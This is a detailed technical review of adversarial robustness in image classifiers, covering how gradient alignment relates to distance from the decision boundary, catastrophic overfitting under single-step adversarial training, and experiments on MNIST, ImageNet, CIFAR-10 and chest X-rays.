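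Experimental evidence on the size of the gap is mixed. Etmann and colleagues compared ρ̃(x) with the length of the perturbation found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, using 1,000 validation images for each of two models, one for ImageNet and one for MNIST. The correlation was high for both models, and they concluded that ρ̃ approximates the true distance adequately. However, the correlation can be high even if the estimates are consistently too short or too long.

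Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues made the same comparison for six datasets (MNIST, its digits 3 and 5 alone, CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and two synthetic collections) and three training methods (ordinary training, PGD training and training with an alignment penalty). The linearised distance closely matched the attack's result for only a minority of the dataset and method combinations. They suggest that this mismatch is one reason alignment and robustness correlate imperfectly.

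The attack gives only an upper bound on ρ(x). If it finds a perturbation shorter than the linearised distance ρ̃(x), then ρ̃(x) must overestimate ρ(x) at that image. If the perturbation it finds is longer, ρ̃(x) may be an underestimate, or the attack may have missed a closer boundary point.

*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) computed boundary points directly and compared their distances from the image with a first-order estimate. The estimate was significantly too short unless the image was within 0.01 of the boundary. Searching for the boundary along the gradient's direction gave much better distances. In these networks, the gradient was a better guide to the boundary's direction than to its distance.

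These errors may matter less for comparisons between models. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found that first-order estimates can be far too long or too short for single images, but that their mean was very similar to that from constrained optimisation, a slower and more accurate search. Errors in the two directions can cancel in an average. The curvature gap could therefore weaken a link between alignment and distance across individual images while leaving a link between model medians largely intact.

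### Gradient agreement and its collapse in single-step training

The linearised distance is more accurate if the gradient hardly changes around the image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion partly measure this change by comparing the loss gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. They call the measure gradient alignment, but "gradient agreement" is less ambiguous.

Gradient agreement does not measure changes in the gradient's length, like the one from 4 to 1 in the one-pixel example, so ρ̃(x) can be inaccurate even when agreement is high. It also uses the loss instead of the logits. With more than two classes, the loss gradient weights the logit differences by the class probabilities, so its direction can change even where every logit is linear. Agreement can therefore be low even when ρ̃(x) is accurate.

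Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the measure to explain why training with a one-step attack can fail. The attack they studied, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes less computation than PGD because it needs only one gradient. It changes every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. This single step is the best possible attack if the loss is linear throughout the allowed range of perturbations. When the loss is nonlinear, the step can miss the worst perturbation, so the network learns to resist only a weak attack.

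In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the average PGD loss never exceeded the average FGSM loss by more than 5% until accuracy under PGD collapsed. Gradient agreement then fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, and the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. This failure is called catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the cause in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, which failed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Many of its units were off at the original image but close to switching, and random noise of the allowed size turned nearly half of them on, moving the image into a region with a very different gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient agreement from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse.

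Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that starting the attack from a random point near the image, which had seemed to prevent the failure, only raised the largest perturbation size at which FGSM training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. They traced the benefit to shorter perturbations, over which the linear approximation is more accurate. Taking a smaller step without randomness worked about as well, with 45.35% robust accuracy compared with 45.60% for the random start.

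GradAlign adds a term to the loss that penalises low gradient agreement. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse even at a perturbation size of 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that later methods based on random noise still collapse at larger perturbation sizes. ELLE, an alternative to GradAlign, takes two random points near the image and a third point between them. If the loss is linear, its value at the third point is the matching weighted average of its values at the other two, and ELLE penalises deviations from that average.

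Low agreement is a sign of the collapse but may not cause it. In experiments with a simple network, *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that high local linearity might be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. A network can thus stay robust while its gradients vary more than GradAlign would allow.

Measurements during training show that the gradients change shortly before robustness falls. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, track the cosine between the loss gradients before and after the attack step, which training computes anyway. In one FGSM run, this cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. For a small step of size a in direction v, they derive the approximation

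1 − cosine ≈ (a²/2)·‖h‖²,

where h is the part of Hv/‖∇L‖ at right angles to the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Only the part of the change that turns the gradient counts. A change in length along the gradient's own direction drops out.

They also tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. A short step could thus cross the decision boundary while a longer step in the same direction ended back in the correct class. Training had made the network robust at the endpoints of the training attack but had left the boundary close to the images.

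Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, measured a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches as it underwent catastrophic overfitting. Between two successive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack and the PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

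At a finer resolution and over three runs, Pan reports that this cosine declined more gradually, from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Smoothing the curves may explain part of this gradual decline, because the cosine in the coarser series was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the collapse. Images whose correct class had the smallest logit lead over the rival class tended to lose robustness first. For a correctly classified image, this lead is the numerator of ρ̃(x).

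Pan's explanation focuses more on the weights than on the attack. Moving the weights in a straight line from their running average to the collapsed network changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. In Pan's account, training barely pushes the weights back because the loss barely changes. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint.

### Robust networks whose gradients disagree

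Robust training usually makes a network more linear around its images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that the ELLE error, measured on 10,000 ImageNet images with perturbations of up to 4/255, was about two orders of magnitude smaller in two robust models than in an ordinary one. The model trained with PGD had a mean error of 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 56.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The other model, trained with a penalty on gradient length, had a mean error of 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ and 51.58% accuracy.

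The more robust of the two was therefore also more linear. However, this error measures differences in the loss, so making the loss flatter overall can reduce it even if the gradient changes direction as much as before. The standard deviations were several times larger than the means, which suggests that a small share of the images had much larger errors than the rest.

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) found the opposite order for gradient agreement under PGD attacks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. He trained one network on unperturbed images and two on a mixture of unperturbed and PGD-attacked images, with maximum-norm perturbations of 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other. He then attacked 3,000 correctly classified images per network with 20 steps of PGD at size 0.1 and computed the cosine between the loss gradients at successive steps.

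At the first step, the average cosine was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 but only 0.198 for the network trained at 0.2. The second network was nevertheless the more robust one:

| Training | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD at 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD at 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

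At the larger perturbation size, the network with the lower agreement kept 68.24% accuracy and the other kept 8.35%. At 0.1, the size at which Durgule recorded the attacks, their accuracies differed by only about two percentage points, despite the large difference in agreement. The average losses at the end of these attacks were also similar, at 0.388 and 0.440.

Gradient agreement and distance to the decision boundary are different properties, since the gradient can turn repeatedly along a path that never reaches the boundary. Agreement helps show how far a linear estimate is reliable, but it does not replace the estimate.

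Durgule suggests that training at 0.2 flattens the loss around the images, so the attack has no clear direction until later steps. That network's agreement did rise over the later steps, but he did not test the explanation. Low agreement can also accompany gradient masking, in which a network resists gradient-based attacks without being robust, and Durgule measured robust accuracy only with PGD. The study is a single-author preprint on one dataset and one small network, with two convolutional layers and one linear layer.

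## Measurements across models and on single images

The gaps between alignment and boundary distance can be small or large, so only measurements can show whether the two rise together in trained networks. In the main test, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in June 2019, Etmann and colleagues measured both in one series of networks for MNIST and another for ImageNet. In each series, median alignment increased with median boundary distance from network to network, although on MNIST the increase eventually stopped. Across single images within one network, the two were closely related on MNIST but not visibly related on ImageNet.

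Comparing networks tests for a median-level link between alignment and robustness, which would make alignment useful for ranking networks by robustness. Comparing images tests for a pointwise link, which would be needed to find the images on which a given network is easiest to fool.

### The networks and the attacks

Etmann and colleagues trained all their networks with double backpropagation and varied only λ, the weight of the penalty on the loss gradient, so that the networks would differ in robustness but in little else.

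The MNIST series had 16 networks, with λ from 10 to 180,000. The series stopped at 180,000 because the models began to degenerate at larger values. Each network had three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, and max pooling after each. These were followed by a layer of 128 units and the output layer. Training took 200 passes through the data.

The ImageNet experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections. Each network started from the same pretrained weights and trained with the penalty for 35 more epochs. The experiments covered seven values of λ, from 10⁴ to 10⁷ in steps of half a power of ten.

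They then took 1,000 validation images per network and estimated the boundary distance with the Carlini-Wagner attack, Euclidean PGD, and the gradient attack, which computes the loss gradient once and searches along its direction for the closest adversarial example. They also computed the linearised distance ρ̃(x), which required a million gradients for each ImageNet network. Because some distances were extreme, especially with the gradient attack, they compared medians instead of means.

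### Medians across the two series

On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median boundary distance throughout the series, and more steeply towards the robust end. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off. PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack consistently found shorter perturbations than the gradient attack on ImageNet, as expected. All three attacks and the linearised distance still gave curves of the same general shape, so the pattern does not depend on the choice of attack.

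A bias-free network has α†(x) = ρ̃(x) at every image, so its medians would lie on a straight line through the origin. Both measured curves bend, so the ratio of alignment to distance changed along each series, and something besides distance must have affected alignment.

In the slides for the 2019 talk by Etmann and colleagues, the axes for MNIST run from about 1.5 to 3 for distance and from about 2.5 to 4.5 for alignment. Alignment was thus larger than distance, so the two are not equal as they are in the linear case, though they still tend to rise together.

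For ImageNet, the axes run from 50 to 400 for distance and from 100 to 400 for alignment. These numbers are large probably because the pixel values run from 0 to 255. ResNet-50 usually takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color channels, or 150,528 values. If the values ran from 0 to 1, an all-black image and an all-white one would be only 388 apart, so median distances of several hundred would not make sense. Dividing by 255 gives distances between about 0.2 and 1.6 and alignments between about 0.4 and 1.6.

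The resemblance was weak in absolute terms, even in the most robust ImageNet network. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an image with a root mean square value of 0.5 has length 194, so an alignment of 1.6 corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.008. The typical gradient was therefore almost at right angles to the image. A person can still recognise a dog in such a gradient because its edges are in the right places, which takes only a small overlap between the gradient and the image as vectors.

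### Single images within one network

Etmann and colleagues also plotted alignment against linearised distance for individual images within a single network. The two were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no correlation for any of the ImageNet networks in the series. These findings are based on the plots, not on correlation coefficients, so a weak relation on ImageNet remains possible.

The scatter in the plots must come from the rival-class gap or the offset gap, not from inaccurate distances. The plots show ρ̃(x) itself, so the curvature gap cannot have caused the scatter, and ρ̃(x) correlated closely with the Carlini-Wagner distance on both datasets anyway.

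The rival-class gap is an unlikely cause, because Etmann and colleagues report that their observations also hold for the binarised alignment, which lacks this gap. That leaves the offset gap, so on ImageNet the part of the logit difference that comes from the biases must have varied enough between images to hide any relation.

### How medians can rise without a pointwise link

Etmann and colleagues give a statistical explanation for the ImageNet medians. Alignment is the absolute value of x·ĝ, where ĝ is the predicted logit's gradient scaled to length 1. On ImageNet, the median of x·ĝ was close to zero, so about half of the images had a negative value. Median alignment is then the median distance of x·ĝ from its centre, which rises when the values spread further in both directions.

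Suppose that x·ĝ follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in a fragile network and 3 in a robust one. Half of any normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean, so the median alignments are 0.67 and 2.02.

Now suppose that the boundary distances have a median of 1 in the fragile network and 3 in the robust one, and that within each network they are independent of x·ĝ, so an image's alignment does not help predict its distance. Median distance and median alignment both triple from the fragile network to the robust one. A plot of the images from both networks together would show a correlation, but it would come entirely from the difference between the networks.

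Alignment can also rise with distance across images within each network but not from one network to another. Suppose one network has distances of 1, 2 and 3 at three images, and another has distances of 3, 4 and 5 at the same images. Both have alignments of 3, 4 and 5. Within each network, alignment rises in step with distance. But the median distance is 2 in the first network and 4 in the second, while the median alignment is 4 in both. Evidence of a link within networks is therefore not evidence of a link between them, or vice versa.

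A median of zero also raises a question about what alignment measures on ImageNet. Alignment uses the absolute value of the inner product, so a gradient that resembles the photographic negative of the image counts as aligned. In a linear two-class classifier, the sign of the inner product only distinguishes the two classes. In a deep network without biases, the inner product of the image with the gradient of the logit difference equals the predicted class's lead over its rival, which is always positive. Biases add an offset to this lead, and the inner product can be negative only if the offset outweighs it. Etmann and colleagues report a median of zero for the gradient of the predicted logit alone. If the median is also close to zero for the logit difference, the offset was larger than the inner product for about half of the images.

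Random gradient directions would also produce values centred on zero. For a random direction in d dimensions, x·ĝ has a standard deviation of ‖x‖/√d, the root mean square of the pixel values. In the rough calculation above, this is 0.5, so the median alignment would be about 0.34. The alignment axis for the ImageNet series starts at about 0.4 on the same scale. By this estimate, the gradients of the least robust networks aligned with the image about as much as random directions would, and those of the most robust network aligned several times as much.

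### The offset as an explanation

Etmann and colleagues wanted to know why the MNIST curve levelled off and why only MNIST showed a pointwise link. They compared the sizes of the terms in their upper bounds on ρ̃(x) along each series and then checked the result on the logit difference itself.

| Quantity | ImageNet, from fragile to robust | MNIST, from fragile to robust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of α† in the sum of α† and the offset gap | from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 | starts close to 1, then falls strongly |
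| Share of α in the wider bound, which also includes the limit on the rival-class gap | grows about sevenfold | roughly constant |
| Median size of the gradient part, divided by the median logit difference | from about 40% to almost 100% | close to 100% up to a median ρ̃ of about 2.4, then below 50% |

A share of 0.55 means that the offset gap is about 80% as large as the binarised alignment, and a share of 0.85 means that it is about 18% as large. So as the ImageNet networks became more robust, their logit differences depended less on the biases and more on the product of image and gradient. The MNIST networks changed in the opposite direction.

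The last row of the table corrects a slip in the paper. The text reports the rise from 40% to almost 100% for MNIST, but the next paragraph says that the MNIST ratio starts close to 1 and then drops. The caption of the corresponding figure and the slides of Etmann and colleagues both attribute the rise to ImageNet, and the ImageNet axis in the slides starts at 0.4.

On this account, two effects combine on ImageNet to make the median curve steeper. The boundary moves away from the images, which raises alignment, and the network comes closer to one without biases, in which alignment and linearised distance are equal. On MNIST, the boundary also moves away, but the growing offset makes up more of the logit difference, and the two effects roughly cancel. The strongest evidence for this account is that the gradient part's share collapsed at a median linearised distance of about 2.4, around the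 same point where alignment stopped rising.

Etmann and colleagues suggest a reason for the contrast. ImageNet is a complex problem, so an accurate network has to be very nonlinear, and the gradient penalty makes it less so. MNIST is simple, and a shallow network for it is close to linear from the start. They suggest that the penalty forces this network to rely on larger constant terms. They present the ImageNet explanation as a conjecture, and they did not test either explanation, for example by training networks without biases.

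The paper describes the result in terms of how similar a network is to a linear model, while the slides use the more exact word "homogeneity". A network can have the same gradient everywhere near an image and still have a large offset, so a constant gradient would not by itself make alignment match the distance to the decision boundary.

The second row of the table supports less than Etmann and colleagues conclude from it. They infer from the roughly constant share of α in the wider bound on MNIST that the rival-class term changed little and that the offset alone governs the relation between alignment and robustness. But the limit on the rival-class gap can be far larger than the gap itself. If that limit made up most of the bound, the share would hardly change when the offset did, whatever the effect on alignment.

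Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation anywhere in the ImageNet series, which is also puzzling given the ImageNet numbers. If the offset gap were only about 18% as large as the binarised alignment at most images, ρ̃(x) would be within about 18% of α†(x) there, and the points for the most robust network should lie close to a line. The shares summarise a whole set of images and probably hide large differences between them.

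The share in the last row can hide such differences completely, because it divides one median by another. Etmann and colleagues infer from its value of almost 100% that the offset difference β† is small compared with the gradient part. Four invented images show that this does not follow:

| Image | Gradient part x·g† | Offset β† | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 4 | 3 |
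| C | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| D | −3 | 6 | 3 |

If the gradient g† of the logit difference has length 1 at all four images, the binarised alignments are 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the linearised distances are 1, 3, 1 and 3. Both medians are 2, so the share is 100%, but the correlation between alignment and distance is zero. At images B and D, the offset is larger than the gradient part. The offset can thus explain why alignment and distance are not linked from image to image, even in a network where it appears from the medians to matter little.

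All these shares also depend on where zero lies on the pixel scale, so the difference between MNIST and ImageNet may partly come from how the images were prepared.

### One penalty, one norm and 23 networks

The two series contain 23 networks, only seven of them for ImageNet, and one number, λ, controls the differences within each series. Any property that rises or falls steadily with λ will form a smooth curve when plotted against median distance. A close relation between the medians therefore cannot show that robustness causes alignment, because the penalty may cause both.

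Walker and colleagues showed mathematically that, in a network without biases, only the gradient's component along the image contributes to the logit at that image. A penalty on gradient size can therefore shrink the component at right angles to the image without changing the logit.

For example, a two-class network without biases might have a gradient with a component of 1 along an image of length 5 and a component of 10 at right angles to it. The score is 5, and the alignment is 5/√101, or about 0.50. If the penalty halves the perpendicular component to 5, the score is still 5, but the alignment rises to 5/√26, or about 0.98. The linearised distance equals the alignment here, so it rises by the same amount. Training of this kind raises alignment directly, by reducing the part of the gradient that does not resemble the image.

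Double backpropagation differs slightly from this penalty because it acts on the gradient of the loss, which a network can also shorten by becoming more certain of the correct class. The networks in the 2019 experiment also had biases. Still, the mechanism could explain much of the median-level link under this training method, though it may not operate in the same way when a network becomes robust by training on attacked images. Etmann and colleagues name the training method as the first thing further experiments should vary. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues later measured correlations under PGD training.

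The 2019 paper measures all distances in the Euclidean norm, while much of the work on adversarial training uses the maximum norm. It also leaves open whether the curves would be the same under the maximum norm. The theory gives no reason to expect this, since even linear classifiers with equal alignment can have very different maximum-norm distances to the decision boundary.

The measurements also leave out accuracy, although a network can have large boundary distances because it gives almost the same answer to every image. Etmann and colleagues stopped the MNIST series before the networks degenerated, but they did not report accuracies for the networks that remained. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase in distance among the most robust networks came with a loss of accuracy. This matters particularly for MNIST, because it is the dataset on which alignment stopped rising.

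### Newer architectures

No one appears to have repeated the 2019 measurement of alignment and boundary distance on the same images for the architectures that have since joined or replaced ResNet-50. The most important of these are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how strongly each patch should influence the others. Later studies address parts of the question.

Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, built on the bound but did not test it. They trained a student network on unperturbed images so that its input gradients would resemble those of a robust teacher. This made the student robust, they argued, because matching gradients pass on the teacher's upper bound on linearised distance. But an upper bound only limits how large the distance can be, and the actual distance can be far smaller. They acknowledge that the bound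 is not tight, and that the link between alignment and distance weakens in nonlinear networks.

Chan and colleagues' experiments include an informal comparison across models. Four CIFAR-10 students had teachers trained on a reduced version of ImageNet with larger images, and each student used a different method of enlarging the CIFAR-10 images for the teacher. Under PGD with 100 steps and a maximum-norm perturbation size of 8/255, the students' accuracy was 43.0% with resizing, 42.5% with central padding, 37.6% with random padding and 18.7% with a learned enlargement. Chan and colleagues describe the gradients of the two more robust students as less noisy. This agrees with a median-level link under a different training method, but the evidence comes from only four networks and from pictures judged by eye.

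In the broadest recent comparison, Wang and colleagues used the linearised distance as one of several ways to rank existing classifiers by robustness. They calculated it from ten photographs at a time and measured the share of all classifier pairs that it put in the same order as a 50-step PGD attack. Guessing would give 50%. For 13 networks attacked under the Euclidean norm, nearly all ResNets, the agreement was 86% with photographs of faces and 89% with photographs of places. For 14 networks attacked under the maximum norm, including vision transformers and newer convolutional networks, it was 72% with faces and 80% with places.

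The linearised distance is therefore still somewhat useful for ranking newer models, though apparently less so than for ResNets. The two groups differ in both norm and architecture, so the comparison cannot show which difference lowered the agreement. It also does not cover α(x), which Wang and colleagues did not measure, or single images.

The 2019 diagnosis may not apply to transformers. Splitting a logit into a gradient part and an offset relies on the logits doubling when the image and all biases double. A transformer's logits generally do not, because the transformer multiplies quantities that themselves depend on the image. The remainder after subtracting x·∇Ψᵢ(x) is then no longer constant within a patch of images and no longer comes from the biases alone.

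Transformers also seem to respond less linearly to changes in their input. *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022) moved images along straight lines and followed the resulting path in the network's internal representation. Convolutional networks responded fairly linearly around the data, while the transformers' response was curved. If this extends to the logits, the linearised distance would be a poorer estimate for transformers, and the curvature gap, which played no part in the 2019 scatter plots, could become important.

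In examples from Wang and colleagues, the gradients of ResNets and two newer designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, had relatively continuous patterns. The gradients of ViT, the original vision transformer, and XCiT, a variant, were fragmented and followed the patches into which these networks divide the image. The photograph doesn't contain this patch grid, so the grid increases the gradient's norm without adding much to its inner product with the image. A transformer with this pattern could therefore have lower alignment than a convolutional network at the same boundary distance, and a link between medians measured within one architecture might not hold across architectures.

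## Alignment with the direction towards another class

A saliency map that merely copies the image explains very little about the classifier's decision. To explain why a network classified a digit as a 3 rather than a 5, the map should show which strokes would have to change. The two digits share their lower curve, so the gradient of the difference between their logits can be close to zero there, even though the image is bright. Etmann and colleagues compared the gradient with the whole image, so a gradient that leaves out what the classes share gets a lower alignment score. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) argues that only the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary faithfully explains a linear classifier.

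For example, images might have four pixels, of which the first two are always white. Images of class A also have a white third pixel, (1, 1, 1, 0), and images of class B a white fourth pixel, (1, 1, 0, 1). The most robust linear classifier subtracts the fourth pixel from the third. Its gradient is (0, 0, 1, −1), its boundary lies 0.71 away from both images, and the cosine alignment is 0.41. With 98 shared white pixels instead of two, the distance to the boundary stays the same, but the cosine alignment falls to 0.07.

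The classifier is linear and has no constant term, so the alignment α(x), which is not normalized by the length of the image, still equals the distance to the decision boundary. The objection therefore applies to angles and to how people interpret saliency maps, but not to the theory of the linear case. With two or 98 shared pixels, the gradient is exactly parallel to the line between the two images.

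### Replacing the image with a difference between images

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compare the gradient with a line of this kind. Let i be the true class of the image x, and let j be the other class whose boundary with i is nearest by the linearised distance. If the network classifies x correctly, j is the rival class. The function

ℓ(x) = Ψⱼ(x) − Ψᵢ(x)

increases as class j gains on class i. Let Δx be the shortest vector from x to any image that could belong to class j, whether or not that image appears in the data collection. The Δx alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

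Δx·∇ℓ(x) / (‖Δx‖·‖∇ℓ(x)‖).

A model's Δx alignment is the average over all images.

The cosine alignment discards the sign of the inner product, while the Δx alignment is negative when the gradient points away from the other class. The two measures are related because Δx is the nearest image of the other class minus x.

Earlier studies of two-class linear models found that the gradients of robust models align better with the line between the two class averages. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues argue that a deep network needs a separate direction for each locally linear region, because a single direction is unlikely to suit a whole class of complex images.

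### The distances of two paired images

Their first theorem connects the cosine to boundary distance. Let xᵢ and xⱼ be images of classes i and j, and suppose that the same linear function, ℓ(x) = w·x + b, gives the logit difference at both. Misclassified images have negative distances, so

ρ(xᵢ) = −ℓ(xᵢ)/‖w‖ and ρ(xⱼ) = ℓ(xⱼ)/‖w‖.

In the sum of the two, the constant b cancels:

ρ(xᵢ) + ρ(xⱼ) = w·(xⱼ − xᵢ)/‖w‖ = ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖·cos φ,

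where φ is the angle between the gradient w and the line from xᵢ to xⱼ. The two distances add up to the separation of the images times the cosine.

For example, let xᵢ = (0, 0) and xⱼ = (4, 3), which are 5 apart, and let the boundary be the vertical line where the first coordinate is 1. The distances to the boundary are 1 and 3, and the cosine is 0.8, so the sum of the distances equals 5 · 0.8 = 4. Moving the boundary to 2 makes both distances 2. Moving it to −0.5 misclassifies xᵢ and makes the distances −0.5 and 4.5. The sum is still 4 in both cases. It changes only if the boundary turns, and it reaches its maximum of 5 when the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the images.

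The Δx alignment thus avoids the offset term, and that term is probably why Etmann and colleagues saw no pointwise link on ImageNet. However, the alignment does not show how the sum divides between the two images, so one of them can be very close to the boundary even if the cosine is 1.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The network must be locally linear around both images, and the derivation needs the same linear function on both sides of the boundary. At each image, one of i and j must be the predicted class and the other the class with the nearest boundary. To extend the result from one pair to an average over all images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also assume that every image has exactly one partner in another class and that partners are equally probable. Under these conditions, and if no cosine is negative, the average distance lies between half the smallest separation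 and half the largest, each multiplied by the average cosine.

They consider it unlikely that all of this holds exactly for complex data. For example, several 3s may have the same nearest 5, so the pairing would not be one-to-one.

### Two concentric spheres

The assumptions, except possibly local linearity, hold for a synthetic dataset that Gilmer and colleagues designed. Each class lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1.0 and 1.3. The classes are equally likely, and points are distributed uniformly on each sphere. For any point, the nearest point of the other class is 0.3 away, in the same direction from the centre.

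The most robust classifier compares the norm of a point with 1.15. Its score, ‖x‖ − 1.15, is not linear, but both points of a pair have the same gradient, which points straight outwards. The cosine is therefore 1, and the average distance is 0.3 · 1/2 = 0.15. A threshold of 1.1 would give distances of 0.1 and 0.2, which have the same average.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained networks on these points using ordinary training, PGD training, or training with an alignment penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the Δx alignment from the loss. They estimated the median boundary distance as the size at which a Euclidean PGD attack left half of the test points misclassified.

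| Training | Δx alignment | Boundary distance | Distance divided by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.659 | 0.099 | 0.150 |
| Alignment penalty | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.150 |
| PGD | 0.851 | 0.126 | 0.148 |

The theory predicts a ratio of 0.15, and the measured ratios for all three types of network are very close to this. The ordinary networks classified 99.4% of unperturbed points correctly, although their gradients were on average nearly 50 degrees away from the best direction. On the spheres, Δx is parallel to x, so the Δx alignment equals the cosine alignment and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two measures.

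Li et al. assume that images of real objects form a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. If this surface and the decision boundary are roughly flat, the distance to the boundary is about the distance along the surface times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the surface. A robust network should then have gradients that lie within the surface. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues point out that on the spheres the robust gradient is at right angles to the surface, which counts against this prediction.

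### Estimating Δx with generative networks

For real images, nobody knows the nearest possible member of another class, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimate it with generative adversarial networks. These pair a generator that produces images with a discriminator that learns to detect them.

For datasets with two classes, the generator takes an image and outputs a change to it. The discriminator learns to assign real images to their own class and changed images to their original class. The generator's loss falls when the discriminator assigns a changed image to the other class, and it rises with the length of the change. Ideally, the generator produces the smallest change that turns the image into a convincing member of the other class.

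For collections with many classes, they use an indirect method. It starts from a finished generator G, which turns a class label and a vector z of random numbers into an image. For each image x with n pixel values, an iterative search finds the z that minimises

‖x − G(z, j)‖²/n + λ‖z‖²/n.

The first term keeps the generated image close to x, and the second keeps z among the values used to train the generator. The estimate of Δx is the generated image minus x.

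Both methods were tested on synthetic data with a known Δx. The direct method's estimates had an average cosine similarity with the correct direction of 0.874 (an angle of about 29°) on the spheres and 0.893 (about 27°) on Squares, a set of images of a large or small square with smooth noise added. The indirect method reached 0.661 (about 49°) on a smaller version of Squares. It does worse partly because it has to recreate the background, which the direct method takes from the original image.

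Such errors lower the measured alignment. If the errors are unrelated to the gradient, the indirect method would measure an alignment of 0.66 for a gradient that points exactly along the correct Δx, and lower alignments would shrink by the same factor. For real images, the size of the errors is unknown. The generated MNIST digits almost always resembled the intended class. The generated CIFAR-10 images failed to do so more often, particularly for some classes, such as airplanes, and for scenes with white backgrounds.

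### Ordinary, penalised and PGD-trained networks

The main experiment compared the three training methods on six datasets, with five networks for each combination of method and dataset. The datasets were the spheres, Squares, MNIST, the MNIST digits 3 and 5 alone, CIFAR-10, and chest X-rays labelled for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Robustness is again the perturbation size at which half of the test images are misclassified under PGD. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so perturbation sizes are twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1.

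| Images | Training | Robustness, maximum norm | Robustness, Euclidean norm | Δx alignment | Cosine alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Ordinary | 0.031 | 16.5 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Squares | Penalty | 0.435 | 61.9 | 0.926 | 0.357 |
| Squares | PGD | 0.501 | 61.3 | 0.222 | 0.151 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.171 | 2.19 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| MNIST | Penalty | 0.325 | 3.55 | 0.592 | 0.320 |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.554 | 4.32 | 0.181 | 0.043 |
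| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Penalty | 0.012 | 0.44 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.023 | 0.77 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.006 | 0.73 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Penalty | 0.020 | 2.91 | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| Chest X-rays | PGD | 0.063 | 4.97 | 0.081 | 0.023 |

On all six datasets, PGD training produced higher Δx alignment than ordinary training, and the alignment penalty increased robustness. The penalty reduced accuracy on unperturbed images only slightly, by at most about three percentage points on CIFAR-10. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that alignment and robustness are closely related and that one is a consequence of the other.

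Networks with higher Δx alignment are not always more robust. On MNIST, the penalised networks have an alignment of 0.592 and withstand perturbations of 0.325, while the PGD-trained networks have an alignment of 0.181 and withstand perturbations of 0.554. The difference between the norms does not explain this, because the PGD-trained networks are also more robust in the Euclidean norm, to which the theorem applies. On the X-rays and on the digits 3 and 5, too, the less robust networks have the higher alignment.

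Dividing Euclidean robustness by alignment, as for the spheres, also shows that the theorem fails. If it held, the ratio would be about half the separation between neighbouring classes, which is a property of the data and should hardly depend on training. On MNIST, the ratio is 29 for ordinary training, 6 for the penalty and 24 for PGD.

Penalising the gradient at the training images can change its direction there without keeping it constant all the way to the decision boundary. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that PGD training also makes networks more locally linear and covers the area around the training images more densely. Their separate check of the linearised distance fits this explanation, since that distance was accurate for only a minority of the combinations.

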